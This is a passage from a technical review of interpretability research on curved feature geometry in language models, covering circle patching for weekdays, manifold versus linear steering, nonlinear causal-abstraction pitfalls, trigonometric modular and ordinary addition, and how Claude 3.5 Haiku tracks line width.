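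### What would separate the two accounts

Both accounts treat an activation vector as a sparse sum with a linear decoder, and for some concepts they are hard to tell apart. For example, seven weekday vectors with the similarities used earlier to derive the circle are linearly independent. Taken alone, they satisfy the condition of Peng and colleagues with γ of about 0.5, so they could be seven atomic features. But two principal components capture most of their variance, so they could equally be one block with a few weaker dimensions.

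The evidence also comes from different kinds of network. The main tests of block-sparse featurizers used vision models, and *Structuring Sparsity* suggests that language and video may need a different method. Peng and colleagues tested text embeddings and name the internal activations of language models as a next step. Months have twelve names, which could lead a network to learn twelve directions, while the angle of a curve has no such divisions.

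Continuous concepts therefore offer a better test. If the atoms for curve angles are atomic features, separate training runs should find them at the same angles, and their number should stop growing as the dictionary gets larger. If they are tiles, their positions should shift between runs. A similarity threshold of 0.7 is too loose to detect these shifts, because once a dictionary has four evenly spaced atoms in a plane, every direction in that plane matches at least one of them. The 70 per cent persistence figure could therefore include tiles.

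We can also test whether each month has its own atomic feature by counting the dimensions the months occupy. If each did, the months would spread over twelve dimensions, so finding only three, apart from noise, would rule this out. Block-sparse featurizers need a similar check, because a block with a stable rank of three may contain one curved feature or three unrelated straight ones. The separability index of Engels and colleagues could distinguish these cases.

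Failure to find an atomic feature would be weaker evidence, because a standard sparse autoencoder could miss features that a multi-step method would recover. It detects each feature with one linear step and a threshold, as Vompa (2026) points out in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*.

Comparisons of block-sparse featurizers and sparse autoencoders also depend on what counts as one feature. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) looked for small sets of features that would redirect a robot's predicted reach from one object to another. The block-sparse featurizer's features were blocks of three coordinates, and the sparse autoencoder's were atoms with one coordinate each. In edits to the word for the object, an average of 2.15 blocks reproduced 84 per cent of the effect of patching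 the full activation, and 3.5 atoms reproduced 82 per cent. In edits to the image representation, 20 blocks reproduced 85 per cent and 36 atoms reproduced 97 per cent. The block-sparse featurizer needed fewer features in both cases but changed more coordinates.

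## Testing whether a curved feature drives behaviour

GPT-2 stores the days of the week on a circle, but it can't do arithmetic with them. Engels and colleagues gave it 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", and it got 8 right, about as many as guessing would get. On 144 similar problems about months, it got 10 right, while guessing would get 12.

A shape that can be read from a network's activations may play no part in how the network performs a task. The shape may simply reflect which words occur together in text, or the network may use another copy of the same information. To test whether the shape affects the output, a researcher can intervene by keeping the input text fixed, moving the activation vector to another point on the shape, and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

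### Moving the point on the circle

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did much better on the same problems, which pair each day of the week with durations of one to seven days, and each month with durations of one to twelve months.

| Model | Weekdays, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Neither of the two larger models could do the equivalent sums when the prompt used plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

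To test whether these models use the circle, Engels and colleagues intervened on the token that names the starting day. For "Two days from Monday is", the procedure works as follows:

1. Fit a circular probe to the activation vectors at that token. This gives a plane and a position in it for each day.
2. Choose another starting day, such as Thursday, and take its ideal position on the circle, (−0.90, 0.43).
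3. Take the average activation vector over all the prompts and move it within the plane until the probe reads that position.
4. Substitute the result for the original vector and let the model finish.
5. Compare the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) of the original answer, Wednesday, and the new one, Saturday.

Ordinary activation patching copies a real vector, or part of one, from another run, including any other information it carries. In this test, the new position comes from a formula, and step 3 averages out everything outside the plane, including any second copy of "Monday". If the answer still moves to Saturday, two coordinates are enough to determine which day the model uses. The test doesn't show that the circle is necessary, because it never removes the circle while keeping the rest.

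The researchers tried all six other days for each weekday problem and all eleven other months for each month problem, which made 294 weekday patches and 1,584 month patches. In the early layers, setting the point on the circle worked almost as well as copying the token's whole activation vector from a run with the other day or month. The evidence was clearest for weekdays. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

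Patching the circle also usually worked better than patching the top five principal components, even though the circle's plane lies within the space they span. The comparison is uneven because the five-component patch left the rest of the vector unchanged, so other information about the original day could interfere.

Patching only seven points leaves the space between them untested, so Engels and colleagues swept the plane in layer 5 of Mistral, using 100 angles and 21 radii from 0 to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the model's top answer at each point. They concluded that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. The results are good evidence that Mistral uses both dimensions of the plane, but weaker evidence for a continuous circle, because seven linear detectors, one for each day, would also divide the plane into wedges.

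They also repeated the intervention in the plane they had found by clustering the atoms of a sparse autoencoder, without using weekday labels to choose its directions. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average logit difference between the original and new answers was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary circular probe (a more negative number means a stronger shift to the new answer). When they used the layer 8 probes in layer 6, the circular probe had almost no effect, at 0.03, while the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32. A plane fitted to 49 prompts may capture details of one layer that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text does not.

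### Why a straight path can miss the days in between

Circle patching moves the activation vector from one day to another in a single step. Steering can instead move it gradually, so the path matters. The usual method follows a straight line between two average activations, while manifold steering follows the curve on which the natural activations lie.

On a circle of radius 1, Monday is at 0 degrees and Thursday is at 154. The midpoint of the straight line between them is cos(77°) = 0.22 from the centre, where no day's activation lies. Its angle is 77 degrees, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it's only slightly closer to those days (0.81) than to Monday and Thursday (0.97).

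The straight path also changes angle unevenly. A quarter of the way along, it has turned only 12 degrees and is still in Monday's part of the plane. It crosses Tuesday's and Wednesday's parts in the middle 29 per cent of its length, whereas those two days take up 67 per cent of the path along the circle. So even a model that responds only to the angle would seem to jump from Monday to Thursday under straight-line steering. A model that also responds to the radius might give an answer that isn't a day of the week.

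### Comparing activations with outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether a curved feature drives behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, using arithmetic problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They fitted a curve through the average activation vector for each answer, taken at layer 28 on the last token of the prompt. They then fitted a second curve to the model's outputs.

For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities: one for each day and one for everything else. The researchers took the square root of each probability and measured the Hellinger distance,

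d(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)).

The distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no answer in common. If the model were certain of every answer, the outputs for any two days would be 1 apart and would have no order. The order comes from the probability the model gives to neighbouring days. If it gives the right day 90 per cent and each neighbour 5 per cent, the outputs are 0.76 apart for adjacent days, 0.97 for days two apart, and 1 for days three apart. These differences are enough to arrange the outputs in a loop, and Wurgaft and colleagues found such a loop in the real outputs for weekdays and months. Letters and ages formed open curves.

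Distances along the two curves were nearly proportional, which the researchers call an approximate isometry. The correlation was 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

The choice of measure explains part of this gap. Wherever a curve bends, straight-line distances are shorter than distances along it, so they would fit poorly even if the two curves were barely related. The high correlations along the curves are a reason to intervene, but they don't establish that one curve produces the other, because curves through the same ordered values tend to correlate highly anyway.

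### Steering along the curve

For each pair of values, such as Tuesday and Friday, Wurgaft and colleagues placed 50 points along either a curve or a straight line between the two values' average activations. They substituted each point into the model's activations for 16 prompts and averaged the outputs. Along the curve, probability moved smoothly from one value to the next. Along the straight line, it jumped between distant values, and near the middle the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any single value of the concept.

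To measure how natural an output p was, they found the closest point q on the output curve and calculated the Bhattacharyya distance between the two, −ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ). They added up this distance over the 50 points, so a lower total indicates more natural outputs. The total was on average 2.8 times lower for the curved paths.

The ratio doesn't show that scores for weekdays and ages differ greatly in scale. For weekdays, the straight path scored 0.93 in total, or about 0.02 per point. If natural outputs are confident, an even split between Monday and Thursday would score about 0.35 at a single point, so most of the straight path's weekday outputs were close to natural ones. For ages, the straight path averaged 0.27 per point and the curved path averaged 0.10.

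The scoring also favours the curved path. Both curves pass exactly through the averages for each value, so the output should be nearly natural whenever a path reaches one of these averages, regardless of the curve's shape between them. The curved path from age 36 to age 91 passes through 54 other averages. A useful control would be a curve through the same averages in scrambled order.

### From outputs back to activations

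The researchers also ran the test in reverse, which they call pullback. They started from a path along the output curve and searched for activation vectors that would produce those outputs. The search began from a straight line and could adjust 32 of the 64 principal components. Nothing in it directly rewarded closeness to the activation curve. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed that curve:

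| Task | Deviation, curved path | Deviation, straight path | R² with the activation curve, pullback path | R² with the activation curve, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Many different activation vectors can produce the same output, so the search could have succeeded far from the curve. Instead, it moved towards the curve in all four tasks, which is probably the study's best evidence that the shape affects what the later layers compute.

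The match is only partial, especially for ages. The R² also covers only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so it ignores any deviation in other directions. For months, letters and ages, the researchers penalised unusual vector lengths to keep the search away from what they call a shortcut with very long vectors. So activations off the curve can apparently produce natural outputs too.

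### Two-dimensional and visual examples

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to surfaces. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a 2,048-word random walk between neighbouring squares. The model learned from this text alone to predict which words could come next, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the predictions across the grid in one direction and barely changed their position in the other. The researchers invented the layout for the experiment, so the model can't have learned the sheet from word statistics in its training data.

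The researchers also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Images decoded along the straight path between two positions showed a blurred or ambiguous car that suddenly jumped to its destination. Along the curved path, the car moved smoothly up the hill. These images are better evidence than the correlation of 0.99 between activation and output distances, because the "outputs" here were probabilities that the researchers calculated from the activations' distances to points on the activation curve, which almost guaranteed a close match.

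### Unmatched comparisons

In the language tasks, manifold steering replaced 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation vector, while linear steering replaced the entire vector. Some of the 2.8-fold difference could therefore come from how much each method overwrote rather than from the shape of the path.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, ran the same four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and limited both methods to 64 components. The labelled curve's advantage over the straight line almost vanished. The curve's deviation was nearly the same as the line's for weekdays (0.1011 against 0.1014), slightly better for letters (0.023 against 0.026), and slightly worse for months (0.115 against 0.112) and ages (0.208 against 0.188).

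This shows that following the curve isn't enough to produce natural outputs. It doesn't refute the original result, because neither method steered well in the new setting. On the weekday paths, the model's top answer was a weekday at only 4 or 5 per cent of the points.

Oozeer and colleagues also wanted to steer without labelled averages or a preset order for the values. They trained a small network to give each activation vector new coordinates, so that distances between coordinates match the Hellinger distances between outputs. Steering then follows the shortest path under this learned measure. The researcher supplies only the list of possible answers, such as the names of the seven days.

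The learned paths deviated far less than both older methods on weekdays (0.009) and months (0.046), but did worse on letters (0.035) and ages (0.531). They put more probability on the target value in all four tasks. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unequal, because the learned paths replaced all 4,096 coordinates while the older methods replaced only 64 components. When they trained similar networks on the 64 components and tested them on weekdays and months, steering along the learned paths had no more effect than steering along a straight line.

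The two studies therefore have opposite imbalances, because one used full replacement for the straight path and the other used it for the learned path. A test without this imbalance would try every path with both kinds of replacement.

Steering at layer 28 changes the model's answer directly, because that layer is only a few layers from the output and the model has largely computed its answer by the last token. Circle patching changes the starting day in an early layer, before the model has added the duration, so it's better evidence that the model calculates with a curved feature. Wurgaft and colleagues list intermediate quantities like the starting day as future work.

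### Beliefs about a distribution

*The Shape of Beliefs* applies manifold steering to a quantity not stated in the prompt. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution. When the researchers varied the mean and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve.

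*The Shape of Beliefs* then reports an attempt to shift the model's belief from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by moving its activations halfway towards the average activation for 700. This shifted the mean but also made the distribution much wider. Following the curve kept the width much closer to 100. A third method, which steered with a family of linear probes for different means, preserved the width only between about 300 and 500.

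The straight path did not have to widen the distribution. These interventions were in the last layer, where the model only rescales the vector and applies a linear map to get the logits. If the rescaling made no difference, the logits at the halfway point would be the average of the logits at the two ends. For two perfect normal distributions with equal widths, this average gives another normal distribution with the same width and a mean of 500. The failure of the straight path therefore depends on how this model represents the distributions, not just on the activations forming a curve.

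This experiment measures success by the width of a distribution, which has a clear meaning, rather than by distance from a fitted curve. However, it covers only numerical sequences and compares the steering methods mainly through plots.

### Concepts without an obvious order

Weekdays, ages and means have a natural order, and the value appears in the model's answer. It's harder to say what curve a trait such as rudeness should follow. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested curved steering on eight such traits in two small models. For each trait, it had only two classes of examples, those with the trait and those without.

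One method uses polynomial kernel PCA, which works like ordinary PCA on an expanded list of coordinates that includes products such as x₁² and x₁x₂. The method averages each class's activations in the new coordinates and moves the current activation along the straight line between the averages, which corresponds to a curved path in the original activation space. It then converts the result back to an ordinary activation vector. This conversion is approximate, so the method also restores the part of the original vector that the kernel coordinates don't capture.

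For the first four traits, Raval and colleagues measured the increase in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the trait in a two-option question. For the others, they had a language model rate the trait in freely written text from 0 to 100 and reported the increase in the rating. "Corrigible" here means willing to accept correction.

| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
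|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigible | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Sad | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excited | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humorous | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rude | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

The curved method won 10 of the 16 comparisons, lost five and tied one, though Raval and colleagues describe it as consistently better. Some of the losses were large. On the two-option questions in Phi, the curved method beat the straight method, which barely changed the answers.

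Unlike the weekday experiments, these scores measure how strongly a trait appears, and a stronger effect may come with less natural text. They also don't show that a trait such as power-seeking lies on a particular curve that the model uses, because a flexible method can beat a single direction just by adapting to the input. Raval and colleagues found some support for this explanation in the Llama data on corrigibility, where different clusters of activations had different best steering directions. But corrigibility was also the only two-option trait on which the curved method lost in Llama.

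### When any algorithm fits

More flexible methods create another problem, which *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) states as a theorem. The theorem concerns causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. For example, an algorithm for the weekday problems might store the starting day and the duration as separate variables. To test it, the researcher uses an invertible map to convert activation vectors into new coordinates and assigns some of the coordinates to each variable. The researcher then swaps the "starting day" coordinates between two runs and converts back, which should change the output exactly as the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that do so.

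The map is usually a rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that if it can be any invertible function, the test succeeds for any algorithm under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit, in order, into the network's layers.
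- The network solves the task.

The reason is that the map can act as a lookup table. Each activation vector identifies its prompt, so the map can give every prompt its own code. After a swap, the mixed code identifies both prompts, and the map can convert it into a vector that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The map can do this regardless of how the network itself solves the problem.

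Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find a map like the ideal one in the theorem, which the theorem itself doesn't guarantee. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. A nonlinear map aligned this algorithm with randomly initialised Pythia models with 100 per cent accuracy, even though those models can't do the task. It also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models that had never learned the task.

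In a second experiment, a small network took two pairs of inputs and reported whether the pairs were both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the match became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held its intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared. Accuracy also exceeded 80 per cent in a network with random weights.

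One algorithm, which copied the first input to an internal variable, stayed at about 50 per cent even with a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small. The map for the name task failed on test sentences with names that were absent from training. The researchers think that testing for this kind of generalisation could probably distinguish a real finding from a memorised one.

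Restricting the map to linear functions only partly solves the problem. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training. This suggested to Sutter and colleagues that the representations are linear, but they couldn't turn the intuition into an argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task. A linear restriction would also rule out nonlinearly encoded features, such as the onion code in small recurrent networks, which is why Sutter and colleagues call the problem a dilemma.

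Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the right coordinates are positions on a manifold fitted to natural activations. This constrains the choice of coordinates, because nobody adjusted the weekday curve to improve the outputs it produced under steering, whereas Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the swaps succeed. The probe in circle patching is also trained to match the day labels, without using the model's response. Pullback does optimise the outputs, but its evidence comes from comparing the result with a curve fitted beforehand.

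Fitting the curve first doesn't rule out every kind of lookup table. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves through the averages for all the values they steered between, so a list of stored averages would also produce the right answer at each value. Leaving some values out of the fit would be a stronger test. A researcher could fit the curve for ages without the forties, steer to the point where 45 should be, and check whether the model answers "45". An untrained copy of the network should fail the same test.

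## Tracing how a network computes with curved features

Patching and steering can show that a curved feature affects the output, but not how the network computes the output from the feature. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with thousands of neurons processes each token's vector separately. Tracing a computation means finding which heads and neurons read the feature, what they write, and how later components use it.

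### Why gradients can miss a curved feature

A common shortcut for estimating a feature's influence is to calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each component of the activation vector. This can fail when the feature lies on a circle. Suppose a model's logit for "Monday" is 10·cos(θ − t), where θ is the angle of the stored weekday and t is Monday's angle. The derivative with respect to θ is −10·sin(θ − t), which is zero when the stored day is Monday. The angle then seems to have no influence, although half a turn would change the logit from 10 to −10.

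The flat coordinates of the circle's plane, u and v, have a different problem. If Monday lies along u and the later layers are linear in u and v, the logit is 10u. Its gradient at Monday points straight out of the circle, towards activations the network never produces. If the later layers respond only to the angle, the gradient at Monday is zero in both coordinates.

Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at many points on a straight line between two activations, multiplying each by the size of the step. The table compares these methods for a move of 154 degrees, from Monday to Thursday. The figures in brackets are the shares for u and v.

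| Estimated change in the logit | Linear readout | Readout of the angle only |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative by angle × change in angle | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at Monday × displacement | −19.0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, straight line | −19.0 (−19.0, 0) | −19.0 (−19.2, +0.2) |
| Integrated gradients, along the circle | −19.0 (−19.0, 0) | −19.0 (−13.2, −5.8) |
| Actual change after moving the point | −19.0 | −19.0 |

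Integrated gradients usually gives the correct total on either path, but each coordinate's share depends on the path. The shares also depend on the choice of axes, so it makes more sense to score the whole plane as one unit. The total can be wrong for a half turn, because the straight path then runs through the centre of the circle, where the angle jumps. With the angle-only readout, the gradient is zero everywhere else on that path, so the method gives 0 instead of −20.

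A straight path can also cause unrelated effects. In the car-in-a-valley model, for example, Goodfire found that some straight paths between two positions passed through the activation for a third position.

Moving the point along the manifold and recording the output avoids these problems, but it requires a fitted curve and a separate run of the model for every position. Gradients are still useful for narrowing a long list of components, if researchers then test the shortlist with real interventions.

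### Modular addition in small networks

The best-understood example is a small transformer trained to add two numbers a and b modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer network with 512 neurons. It stores each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network then needs the angle of the sum, which it can get from the identities

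cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

For every possible answer c, the network calculates

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc),

which is largest when c is the right answer. This last step is linear, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) can be fixed weights. The multiplication in the first two formulas is not.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 instead of 1, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of the 113 that make a full turn. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong answer scores 1.4.

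Under the identities, only ten directions in the neurons' activations should matter, one cosine and one sine for each frequency. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten, the network's loss (its average prediction error) halved. When they removed only these ten, the loss was worse than random guessing. The formula for the logits also explained 95 per cent of their variance.

That percentage isn't enough to identify the algorithm. A 2023 paper by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this method the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza, in which the network adds the two points on the circle as vectors. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) created artificial outputs for both algorithms and found that the formula for each explained 81 per cent of the variance in the other's outputs.

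Vector addition gets the network halfway. If the two points are at angles A and B, their sum points at (A + B)/2 and has length 2|cos((A − B)/2)|. The network still has to double the angle, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how the neurons do it. Each neuron reads the sum at its own offset φ, sets negative values to zero with a ReLU, and writes a wave in c with twice that offset. If the offsets are spread evenly, the total is close to the integral

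∫ ReLU[cos((A + B)/2 + φ)]·cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(A + B − C),

taken over a full turn, where C is the angle of the answer c. The neurons never multiply a sine by a cosine directly. The cut-off at zero has the same effect once the network adds up many neurons. When A and B are on opposite sides of the circle, their sum is zero and that frequency contributes nothing, so the other frequencies have to make up for it.

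Vector addition may be the usual method even in networks that supposedly use the Clock. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four designs to add modulo 59. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and applied PCA to the inputs of each group. In example networks of three designs, including one that Zhong and colleagues had trained and classified as a Clock, two components explained over 99 per cent of the variance, and the points formed the disc expected from vector addition. The fourth design received the two numbers side by side instead of added or mixed by attention, and it kept the two circles separate, in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Nanda and colleagues therefore seem to have been right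 about what the network calculates, but the trigonometric identities don't describe how its neurons calculate it.

### The number helix in language models

Language models also use circles for ordinary addition, which has no wrap-around. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent correctly. They modelled the activation vector for a number a as a linear combination of nine functions: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a generalized helix. The period of 10 gives 37 the same position as 7, 17 and 27, so it encodes the last digit. The period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

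To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a sum whose first number was something other than a, replaced that number's vector with the helix's version of a, and measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer for a. They compared this with copying in the whole vector for a, its top nine principal components, or a nine-term polynomial fit. The table gives the result at the best layer for each method.

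| Task | Whole vector | Nine components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix reproduced 86 per cent of the effect of the whole vector. It also did better than the principal components when the researchers fitted it to 80 per cent of the numbers and patched in the other 20 per cent, so the helix isn't just a list of stored averages. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect. On three of the other tasks, the helix did worse than the principal components, which suggests that GPT-J also stores numbers in some other way.

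Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. For each component, they measured its total effect on the answer and its direct effect, which excludes anything that passes through later components. The calculation has three stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b. Their effect on the answer is mostly indirect.
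3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read this new helix and raise the logit of the answer.

GPT-J relies mostly on a small part of its network to solve these problems. Twenty of its 448 attention heads accounted for 84 per cent of the heads' combined effect, and eleven MLPs accounted for 95 per cent of the MLPs' effect. Testing over 440,000 neurons one at a time would have taken too long, so the researchers ranked them by gradient. GPT-J still solved 80 per cent of the problems when they left the top 1 per cent intact and fixed the others at their averages. The chosen neurons are therefore nearly sufficient, but a gradient ranking could have missed others that matter.

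Adding numbers by their positions on a straight line requires great precision, even though a line seems simpler than a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 80 per cent for GPT-J. The short-period circles in a helix keep neighbouring numbers far apart.

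The helix also helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Over 70 per cent of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Adding 10 leaves the waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged, and moves the wave with period 100 by only a tenth of a turn. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which suggests that the errors don't come from failing to carry a digit.

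### Months and longer numbers

Circle patching showed that language models use a circle to identify the starting day or month. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B computes the answer by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around this circle. To work out six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 as for other sums, and later converts 14 into February.

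The best evidence comes from patching between tasks. Feucht and colleagues found the subspaces that carry the answer separately for sums, months, weekdays and hours. When they copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months at layer 18, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from "six months after August" into a sum, it answered 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never answered with a month. Patches for 9 and 21 also had different effects, although both numbers stand for September. At the last token, a circular probe couldn't reliably find the answer's own circle until layers 22 to 25.

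The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP, with separate groups of neurons handling different periods. Directions trained only on ordinary sums could also steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours, but they had to make the waves ten times as large as normal, so other parts of the network may also carry the sum.

Longer sums also require carrying digits. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, which writes the answer one digit at a time. The paper proposes that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential" from the columns to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens and ones columns sum to 14 and 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. Errors were most common when this value was close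 to a whole number, where a small inaccuracy can change the carry. Carrying therefore seems to cause errors in this model, unlike in GPT-J.

### Deciding when to break a line

Many texts in a language model's training data have a fixed line width. Predicting a line break requires the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. None of these is in the input, which consists of numbered tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks, using prose they had wrapped to widths from 15 to 150 characters.

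Researchers averaged the activation vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, with 95 per cent of its variance in six dimensions. Despite the curvature, a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Ten atoms from a relative of the sparse autoencoder covered the curve, usually with two active at a time. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in nearly the same places. The researchers suggest that the start of the line of text provides a fixed reference point, which a circle doesn't have.

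The model compares the count with the line width in its attention heads. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and an earlier token's vector by another, and the dot product of the results determines how much attention the earlier token gets. Here, the current token carries the count i, and the previous newline token carries the line width k. If both lay on one circle, the head could rotate the count by a fixed offset ε, and the dot product would be

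cos(w(i + ε))cos(wk) + sin(w(i + ε))sin(wk) = cos(w(k − i − ε)).

The dot product is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored both numbers, i and k, on straight lines, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak at the end of the line.

The real curve has more dimensions, but the heads work the same way. They rotate the curve for the count until each value lines up with a slightly larger line width. One head isn't enough to separate every value. For example, the head that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary head 0 gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Together, three heads with different offsets produce a two-dimensional curve on which every value has its own place.

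Near its end, the network represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. In a three-dimensional projection, such a boundary ranked a real line break above another position 91 per cent of the time.

The count also comes from several heads. Each important head in the first layer estimates how many tokens have passed since the last newline, multiplies by about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding heads from the second layer raises the R² to 0.97.

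Gurnee and colleagues tested this account in three ways. Removing the six-dimensional subspace for the count strongly affected predictions only where the next token was a newline. In one prompt with 50-character lines, the current line had 42 characters and the next word needed ten, so the model predicted a line break. Replacing the count within the six dimensions changed that prediction. They also noticed that some counting heads attend to "@@", which marks a new starting point in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads away from the newline and disrupted the line break. Most of 180 other character pairs had only a moderate effect. This last test is especially convincing because the researchers used the mechanism to predict a new error.

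Results in other models are less clear. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the study on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and reported a disagreement with the original. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

### Features that interact

The line break depends on a combination of features. Suppose that 12 or 6 characters remain and the next word needs 4 or 9. The model should break the line only when 6 remain and the word needs 9. Neither change matters alone, so their separate effects don't add up to the joint effect. The difference is called an interaction:

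interaction = f(both changes) − f(only one) − f(only the other) + f(neither).

If f is 1 for a line break and 0 otherwise, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A factorial design measures the interaction by testing every combination of the features. Changing one feature at a time from the starting case would have shown no effect.

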